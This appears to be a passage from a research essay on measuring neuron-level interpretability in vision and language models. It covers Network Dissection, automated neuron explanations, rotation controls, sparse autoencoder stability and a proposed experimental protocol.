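GoogLeNet ranked first of all 835 models by average interpretability, but fourth of five by number of unique detectors. The rankings can differ this much because the average covers units in nearly all layers, while the detector count covers the different concepts in a single late layer. A large, accurate network can gain new object detectors and still have a lower average if it gains even more units that nobody can interpret.

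The negative correlation across 835 models is better evidence than the result from nine models, but the 835 models are not independent, because many belong to the same families and share training methods. Newer families often use layer normalisation, and units in layer normalisation steps had lower interpretability scores than units in convolutional layers. A design could therefore raise accuracy and lower the interpretability score for different reasons.

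Wider layers tended to have more interpretable units, as the theory of superposition predicts. Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers, but they calculated it from the averages of five groups of layers, which hides most of the variation between individual layers. Width is also related to depth, which had its own effect on the scores.

### Interpretable units during training

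Following one network through training removes some of these confounders, because its architecture and training images stay the same. Zimmermann and colleagues measured a ResNet50 after each of 100 passes through ImageNet. Its average interpretability score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved. Differences between model families therefore cannot fully explain the link between higher accuracy and lower scores.

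Network Dissection also found that the first interpretable units appear early in training. In an AlexNet trained on 205 scene classes, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of 300,000 training steps. At 256 images per step, that is about 2.6 million images, or slightly more than one pass through the data. One unit already matched snowy mountains at step 2,446. Two others responded to roads before one came to respond to cars and the other to airplanes.

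An untrained network has low accuracy and few object detectors, so both must rise at first. This early rise is weak evidence that one depends on the other. Later training is more informative, and there the ResNet50's score moved in the opposite direction from its accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues found a similar pattern for class selectivity in the early and middle layers of a ResNet50, where it peaks early and then falls.

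Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, because these quickly improve its performance, and later replaces them with complex features that people find harder to recognise. Blue in an image, for instance, makes a fish slightly more likely, so detecting it helps early on. Some of the units whose scores fell most fit this description. However, Zhou and colleagues found no sign in their AlexNet that units in the last convolutional layer generally detect textures or materials before they detect objects. The explanation may hold only for some layers or architectures.

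### Explaining the neurons of GPT-2

Researchers cannot show people pictures of what activates a neuron in a language model, but they can show text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to do the reading. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Run a large collection of texts through the model under study, and record how strongly one neuron activates on each token.
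2. Give GPT-4 the texts that activate the neuron most, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a simulator, also GPT-4, only that explanation and some other text, and have it predict the neuron's activation on every token.
4. Score the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Suppose the explanation is "the word Canada", and the simulator predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0) for five tokens, the third of which is "Canada". If the real activations are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2), the correlation is 0.97. If the neuron responds just as strongly to an unrelated word at the start, giving real activations of (8, 0, 8, 0, 0), the correlation drops to 0.61. A polysemantic neuron therefore tends to get a low score unless the explanation covers everything it responds to.

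The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 of these neurons. According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

Bills and colleagues also searched one layer for directions that would be easy to explain, alternately writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it. These directions had an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions, because the search selected them for high scores. But it shows that a layer whose neurons are hard to explain can contain directions that are easy to explain.

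When Bills and colleagues applied the method to larger models, the scores fell steeply. Larger models of the same kind usually predict text better, so this is another negative relation between performance and neuron-level interpretability. OpenAI suggests that the scores may fall because larger models usually have more layers, and neurons in later layers score lower. GPT-4's explanations are another possible cause. Scores improved when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and people still wrote better ones than GPT-4, so the neurons of a larger model might respond to single, coherent concepts that GPT-4 failed to identify.

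High scores also need caution. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even the most confident of these explanations had high error rates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a successor that keeps the general approach but costs about 150 times less, which makes comparisons across many models much more practical.

### Neurons in newer language models

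Arora and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation Transluce, argue that researchers dismissed the neurons of language models too early. Part of their case is that earlier work often treated the wrong numbers as neurons. A transformer's feed-forward block computes the activations of its neurons, then mixes them into an output vector, and researchers had often used the coordinates of that output. Circuits built from the activations themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output, which fits the theory that element-wise activation functions create privileged axes.

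Arora and colleagues then traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in advance, and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital.

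Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name a different state's capital. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

This is good causal evidence that a capable language model has some neurons with recognisable roles, but much weaker evidence about typical neurons. The researchers selected the 23 by hand from 257, and some labels fit loosely. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". Bills and colleagues averaged over all neurons, so both studies can be right even though Llama 3.1 8B is more than five times the size of the largest GPT-2.

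The study also does not compare more accurate models with less accurate ones. It found compact neuron circuits in two Gemma 2 models as well, but compactness and interpretability are different properties. Arora and colleagues suggest that modern designs may be making neurons sparser. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only a few of many separate blocks. If they are right, newer models could be both better and easier to interpret without one causing the other.

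The transformer of Korznikov and colleagues is much sparser. They show the texts that activate 20 randomly chosen neurons, four from each layer, and describe the concepts as clear and specific. Because the neurons were chosen at random, they are better evidence about typical neurons than hand-picked examples would be, but 20 is a small sample and the model is tiny by current standards.

### Olah's curve

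Chris Olah, who researches the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested that interpretability goes up and down as models become more capable. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and learn confused ones instead. As models approach human ability, they learn crisp concepts like those people use, and interpretability rises again. Beyond human ability, it falls because the models rely on concepts that people don't have.

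The ranking from AlexNet to ResNet looks like the rising part of this curve, since better classifiers had units for more concepts. The 835 classifiers don't fit it as well. Many of them are close to human ability at recognising objects in photographs, where the curve should be near its peak, yet the more accurate ones had lower scores. Because the curve doesn't specify where the peak is for a given task, these models could be counted as already past it, and almost any rise or fall could be made to fit afterwards in the same way.

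GPT-2 is a harder case for the conjecture. Its models are far weaker than people at most uses of language, so the fall in scores with size could fit only the early part of the curve, where concepts are confused. If so, scores should recover in stronger models. The neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are compatible with a recovery, but nobody has scored them and GPT-2's neurons with the same explainer and the same choice of layers. An 8-billion-parameter model is also little evidence about the last part of the curve, which concerns systems better than people.

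The more basic difficulty is that Olah's conjecture is about a model's concepts, but all these studies measure individual neurons. As a model improves, it could learn crisper concepts and also store more of them on each neuron, so its concepts would follow Olah's curve while its neurons became harder to interpret.

### Diverse training data

In *Understanding RL vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a model develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They studied an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the game's levels, so researchers can train the agent on as many different ones as they want.

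The reasoning is that a model trained on a few levels can memorise incidental details, such as how blocks are arranged. With enough variety, these details stop being useful and the model has to recognise things that matter on every level, such as enemies, which would also help it on levels it has never seen. The hypothesis therefore predicts that interpretability and accuracy on new data are correlated, because diversity causes both. Hilton and colleagues measured this relationship in their own models and found support for the hypothesis.

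The larger number of detectors in scene networks fits this hypothesis, because photographs of places contain varied combinations of objects. But the difference could also come from the networks' task, or from Network Dissection's list of concepts, many of which come from collections of scene photographs. Some self-supervised networks learned from large and varied collections of images and still developed few object detectors, so diversity alone doesn't seem to be enough. The training task may matter too, since colouring photographs may not require a network to tell a sofa from a bed.

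The CLIP models are the most direct test among the vision studies, since they were trained on 400 times as many images as the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Overall, people did not find the CLIP units clearly easier to predict. However, the CLIP models' later layers had much more interpretable units than their earlier ones, a pattern that was far weaker in the ImageNet models. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that large datasets might make later layers more interpretable at the expense of earlier ones.

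That partly fits the hypothesis, which is about diversity at a particular level of abstraction. A million photographs probably contain all the variety in edges and textures that early layers need, but not all the variety in objects and situations that later layers could use. The loss in early layers remains unexplained. CLIP models also learn to match images with captions instead of assigning them to a fixed set of classes. Zhou and colleagues found many object detectors in a network trained to write captions for a much smaller collection of images, so the captions could have changed CLIP's later layers even without the extra images. To isolate the effect of diversity, researchers would have to train the same architecture on the same task with the same number of images, and vary only how much the images differ from one another.

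## What measuring interpretability separately requires

The comparisons across networks conflict partly because researchers used different scores, such as the number of unique detectors and the average over all units. Both scores depend on what single units respond to, but several other common measures don't, and the rotation argument shows which ones.

### Scores that a rotation cannot change

A network and its rotated copy give identical answers, so any score that depends only on those answers, such as accuracy or robustness to distorted images, cannot measure differences in how interpretable their neurons are. The same is true of some methods for explaining decisions. Saliency methods, for example, produce a heat map of the parts of an image that matter most to the answer. Leavitt and Morcos describe a standard requirement that these methods give the same heat map for two networks with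 the same function. This is sensible when the aim is to explain an answer, but a measure of neuron-level interpretability must be able to give such networks different scores, because their neurons can be very different.

A score can use the hidden layer and still miss the units. Researchers often fit a linear readout to a layer and penalise the sum of its squared weights to prevent overfitting. If w is the best readout for the activations f, then Qw does equally well on the rotated activations Qf:

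(Qw)·(Qf) = w·f

|Qw|² = |w|²

Rotation changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, so it cannot change the readout's accuracy. It also cannot change centred kernel alignment, a popular measure of how similar two representations are. In its usual linear form, this measure depends on a layer only through the products f(x)·f(y) for pairs of images x and y, and rotation preserves all of them. De Varda and colleagues make the same point about representational similarity analysis, a related method that compares distances.

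Penalising the sum of the *absolute* weights instead makes a readout sensitive to the axes, because it favours readouts that use few units. In the fur and wheel example, reading off fur takes weights (1, 0), whose absolute values sum to 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the same readout takes weights (1/√2, −1/√2), and the sum rises to about 1.41. In a layer of 256 units, a rotation can increase the penalty up to 16-fold.

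Since the result now depends on the axes, researchers have to say which ones they used. In a transformer, these could be the neurons inside a block, the coordinates of the block's output, or those of the residual stream. The size of the circuits that Arora and colleagues found depended heavily on this choice, so "the neurons of the model" is too vague a description.

A good score should also stay the same when someone reorders or rescales a ReLU layer's units and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate, since this doesn't change the network's output. The correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of a concept meets this condition. The difference between the unit's average activation with and without the concept doesn't, because doubling the unit's activations and halving the next layer's weights on it doubles the difference.

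### Comparing units with random directions

A score that can change under rotation may not change in practice. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a case of this in BERT, a 2018 language model. They collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons in its final layer. Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in each set, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

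| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues' comparison with random directions shows that the patterns did not depend on the neuron axes. If they had compared neurons only with random sentences, the gap between 80% and 14% would have looked like strong evidence for meaningful neurons.

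The patterns also depended on which collection of text was used. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. It responded most to events with a date in Wikipedia sentences, and to people taking things out of pockets and briefcases in novels. BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection in its own region, so the sentences that activate a neuron most in one collection tend to resemble each other but not those from another.

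The neurons still showed some regularity. In about a quarter of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. About 5.9% of pairs showed the same trend in both novels and a set of Wikipedia passages. By my calculation, about 3% of pairs would do so if the trends in the two collections were unrelated. Testing a neuron on several collections shows which trends hold across them.

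These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's output, which has no activation function, so the result doesn't contradict the 80% loss of detectors in AlexNet. The comparison is necessary because rotation made a large difference to AlexNet and almost none to BERT, and nobody could have told that from the top examples alone.

### Comparing trained networks with untrained ones

A random rotation tests whether the axes matter. To test whether training contributes to this, researchers also need a network of the same architecture with random weights.

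Random networks can look selective. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) describes simulations of randomly connected brain cells in which between 14% and 82% of single cells, depending on the network, were selective for a choice to a statistically significant degree. The significance test compared each cell's score with its score under shuffled labels. This tests whether the cell has any relation to the label, and random connections are enough to create one.

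*PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, explains why shuffled labels can be a weak comparison. Both the networks' activations and the concepts vary smoothly across space. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so every concept in the study passed the test easily. The researchers therefore compared each network with five untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations. They counted a concept only if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of the scores from these other networks. A similar problem arises with images, where an untrained unit that happens to respond to bright areas will match "sky" far better than it matches shuffled labels.

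Saliency research shows the risk of skipping this check. Leavitt and Morcos recount that when other researchers replaced all of a network's weights with random ones, many saliency methods still produced nearly identical heat maps. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and they looked convincing because people also find edges important.

The two controls work best together. The architecture can give a network's native axes an advantage even before training, and researchers can subtract this from the advantage measured after training. De Varda and colleagues used both controls to track how the native axes' advantage grew during training.

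### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Controls don't help much if the score can't separate a good description from a bad one. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this with a unit that responds only to pets and six imagined photographs: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If we score descriptions only on the three photographs that activate the unit, "animal" gets a perfect score, and so does "pet", the correct description. IoU, the overlap score from Network Dissection, is 1 for "pet" but only 0.5 for "animal", because "animal" also covers the three photographs that don't activate the unit.

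They then tested 18 scores in two ways. To make a correct concept too narrow, they deleted half of its labels at random. To make it too broad, they added about as many wrong labels as there were right ones. A sound score should fall in both tests, and to pass, it had to do so for more than 90% of units in both real networks and simulations. Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1 score, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

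The proportion of top images that show the concept is probably the most common evidence in this field. Adding wrong labels never lowered it, because extra labels on other images cannot make the top images match the concept less well.

Most of the other failures involved rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 100 images out of 10,000, and those are the only images of cats. If someone wrongly labels another 100 images as cats, IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. But the labels still agree with the unit on 99% of images, so plain accuracy hardly changes, and it changes even less for rarer concepts.

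How researchers sample the data matters too. Correlation passed both tests when the inputs were a random sample, but failed when half of them came from the unit's strongest activations, because it then detected the extra labels for only about 60% of real units. Bills and colleagues used this kind of sampling for GPT-2, and Oikarinen and colleagues think it explains why some of the highest-scoring explanations turned out to be poor. Researchers sample this way because if a neuron is active on one token in a thousand, a random sample of 50 tokens will usually contain no activations at all. A much larger random sample solves the problem, as does giving each strong activation less weight, in proportion to how heavily the researchers oversampled it.

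Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose meaning they knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88. IoU reached 0.81, the proportion of top inputs 0.67, and correlation with the skewed sampling 0.66. Correlation therefore seems the best default, although hidden units may be harder to score because, unlike output units, they aren't trained to match a concept.

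### What the detector count leaves out

Network Dissection's overlap score is sound, but its results also depend on the activation threshold and the list of concepts. Zhou and colleagues found that at their usual threshold, one unit best matches paintings and another best matches horses, but at a looser threshold both best match the colour brown. Looser thresholds generally produce more colour and texture labels, while stricter ones miss some objects. Both of the painting unit's labels are correct, because it responds to paintings when strongly active and to brown things more generally. A single threshold would show only one of these facts, which is a good reason to examine the full range.

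They list several other biases. Some units respond to concepts missing from the list, such as "the corner of a room", and others to something narrower than any label. A unit for the legs of wooden stools may score too low on "chair" to count as interpretable. Activation maps can be a few pixels out of place, which lowers the overlap. The method also ignores concepts that several units represent jointly, although that is reasonable for a measure of single units.

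These gaps probably don't affect all networks equally, because the list suits networks trained on scenes. The labels also vary in quality. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, human raters accepted Network Dissection's labels for 75% of object units but only 39% of texture units. They accepted 96% of human-written descriptions of those texture units, so the low rate is mostly due to poor labels. I would therefore trust a count of object detectors more than a count of texture detectors.

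The class selectivity index has different problems. According to *Representations learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (2022), Gale and colleagues argued that it can give misleading estimates of selectivity. This can happen because the index compares only average activations. For example, a unit might have an activation of 10 on a tenth of monarch butterflies and zero on the rest, for an average of 1, and an average of 0.01 on other classes. Its index would be (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), or 0.98, even though it misses nine monarchs out of ten. The index can also be too low. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low index. They repeated their experiments with mutual information, which captures such units, and got similar results.

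Even a sound interpretability score needs to be checked with people, since interpretability is meant to help people understand a network. Leavitt and Morcos cite two studies in which saliency maps gave people little or no help in predicting what a network would do. Asking people to make such predictions is a better test than asking them whether a label looks right, because they can find a label plausible without being able to use it.

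### Networks of different sizes

Testing 256 units against 1,197 concepts means 306,432 comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false match, about 15,000 would match by chance, and with 768 units about 46,000 would. To limit false matches, researchers can require much stronger evidence for each match. *ConceptTracer* (2026) uses shuffling to estimate how often chance alone would produce each score. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) calculates the probability with a formula that assumes different neurons' scores are independent, which is doubtful because neurons in the same layer share their inputs.

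Rotation offers a simpler correction. A rotated layer has exactly as many units as the original and the same relations among its inputs, so it has the same number of chances to match something by luck. It doesn't remove every effect of size, however, as an invented example shows. Suppose two networks are equally accurate:

| Invented example | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 256 | 768 |
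| Unique detectors | 60 | 90 |
| Unique detectors after a random rotation | 12 | 45 |
| Unique detectors as a share of units | 23% | 12% |
| Gain over rotation | 48 | 45 |

B is more interpretable by raw count, but A is about twice as interpretable by share of units and slightly ahead by gain over rotation. The count and the share disagree much as they did for the architectures that Zhou and colleagues ranked. Half of B's detectors would be there even with random axes. Only the gain reflects this, because it measures how much the network's own axes contribute.

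The share is easy to misread because it counts each concept only once. If B has three units for every concept it detects, 270 of its 768 units, or 35%, match a concept. If A has one unit per concept, its figure stays at 23%, and B's units are then easier to interpret than A's. Researchers should therefore report the total number of matching units as well as the number of distinct concepts.

The difference between 48 and 45 also means little. Suppose the gain has a standard deviation of about 5 across training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. Even with five runs of each network, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 3, as large as the difference itself. With one run of each, the standard error would be about 7, and the comparison would be nearly worthless.

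I made the two networks equally accurate to avoid confusing the effects of design with those of training. Interpretability can fall while accuracy is still rising, as it did in the ResNet50 that Zimmermann and colleagues followed. Comparing one design early in training with another late in training could therefore show a difference in interpretability that design did not cause.

### Sparse autoencoders measure a different basis

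The sparse autoencoders that many researchers use instead of neurons turn an activation vector h into a longer, mostly zero list of features z and then reconstruct h from it:

z = σ(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here σ is an activation function such as ReLU. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction in the original space.

If we rotate the layer, so that h becomes Qh, and replace Wₑ with WₑQᵀ, W_d with QW_d and b_d with Qb_d, every feature's activation on every input stays the same, and so does the reconstruction error. A layer with interpretable neurons and a rotated copy without them can therefore have equally good autoencoders, so a high autoencoder score is not evidence that a layer's neurons are interpretable. At most, it supports the weaker claim that networks represent concepts along *some* directions.

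Even for that claim, the scores need to be compared with those from an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored the features by how well a language model's descriptions predicted their activations, much as Bills and colleagues had scored neurons. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

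A random network can get high scores without having learned anything, because it still turns the same word into a similar vector each time. An autoencoder can therefore find features for single words, and a description like "the word Canada" fits such a feature very well. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. They also found a difference between trained and random networks that the scores did not reflect. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained networks, but stayed tied to one or a few in random ones.

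*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for autoencoders with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. When a readout could use five features to detect a concept, these autoencoders did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones.

The features also depend on the autoencoder's random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would almost never reach. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in almost all of them or in almost none.

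Removing a set of unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, even though the two sets were active about equally often. The unstable features also tended to have shallower descriptions. About 39% of these mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable features.

Although the unstable features pointed in different directions in each run, together they covered much the same region of the space. Within that region, many sets of axes seem to work about equally well, and the seed determines which one the autoencoder finds. The autoencoder was supposed to avoid the ambiguity that rotation creates for neurons, but it still has a smaller form of it.

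Stability scores need controls too. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes one reported improvement in stability to the autoencoders' shared starting weights. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, describes a different problem in nine copies of a 70-million-parameter model trained from different seeds. In the middle layers, at least 99% of autoencoder features had a counterpart in another copy with a cosine similarity above 0.5. But an autoencoder trained on one copy failed on another, often reconstructing its activations less accurately than guessing the average would. After a single rotation of the activations, the same autoencoder explained 85–99% of their variance.

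McCann concludes that the copies' axes differ by a completely random rotation. If so, it is surprising that the feature directions matched before anyone undid the rotation. Autoencoders with shared starting weights would explain the match, but that is a guess. The conclusion also seems at odds with the small advantage for native axes that de Varda and colleagues found in models of the same family, including this size, but McCann's tests probably cannot detect so small an effect. Two of them, which measure the rotation's distance from no rotation and the angles it turns through, would give almost the same result for a random rotation as for identical axes in a different order. A third test checks for reordering and finds no more agreement than chance, but noise could hide a slight preference for the native axes.

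### A protocol

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether batch normalisation makes units less interpretable at equal accuracy. The procedure below uses the rotations from de Varda and colleagues and the scoring from Oikarinen and colleagues. The numbers are my suggestions.

1. Write down a prediction that could fail. Leavitt and Morcos give "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" as an example of one that cannot, because nobody could say what would refute it. A better one is that batch normalisation will reduce the gain over rotation by at least ten concepts.
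2. Name the layer and the axes, such as the last convolutional layer after its ReLU, with one axis per unit. Use the same width in both conditions.
3. Train at least five networks per condition from different seeds. Save each one before training and again when it reaches an agreed test accuracy, so that the two groups match to within half a point.
4. Run all the saved networks on labelled images that none of them trained on. Use half of the images to find the concept that correlates best with each unit, positively or negatively, and the other half to measure that correlation. Otherwise the search for the best match inflates the score. Include every activation, not just the strongest.
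5. Repeat the previous step after ten random rotations of each layer. Also search for the rotation that gives the best match on the first half of the images, which shows how far the native axes are from the best possible ones.
6. Using one fixed cutoff throughout, count the distinct concepts and the total number of matching units. Subtract the average count after rotation, then subtract the same difference for the untrained network. Check whether the result survives other cutoffs and a second collection of images.
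7. Compare the two conditions with each *network* as one observation. The 256 units of a single network are not 256 independent results.
8. Pick 50 units and 50 rotated directions at random from each condition. Show people examples from across the activation range and ask which of two new images will activate the unit or direction more, without telling them which kind it is.

If the networks with batch normalisation have a clearly smaller gain and people also find their units harder to predict, the researcher can conclude that batch normalisation made units less interpretable without lowering accuracy. If people and the score disagree, the concept list is the first thing to suspect. If there is no difference, the claim that accuracy determines interpretability has passed one test, but testing another change to training could still refute it.
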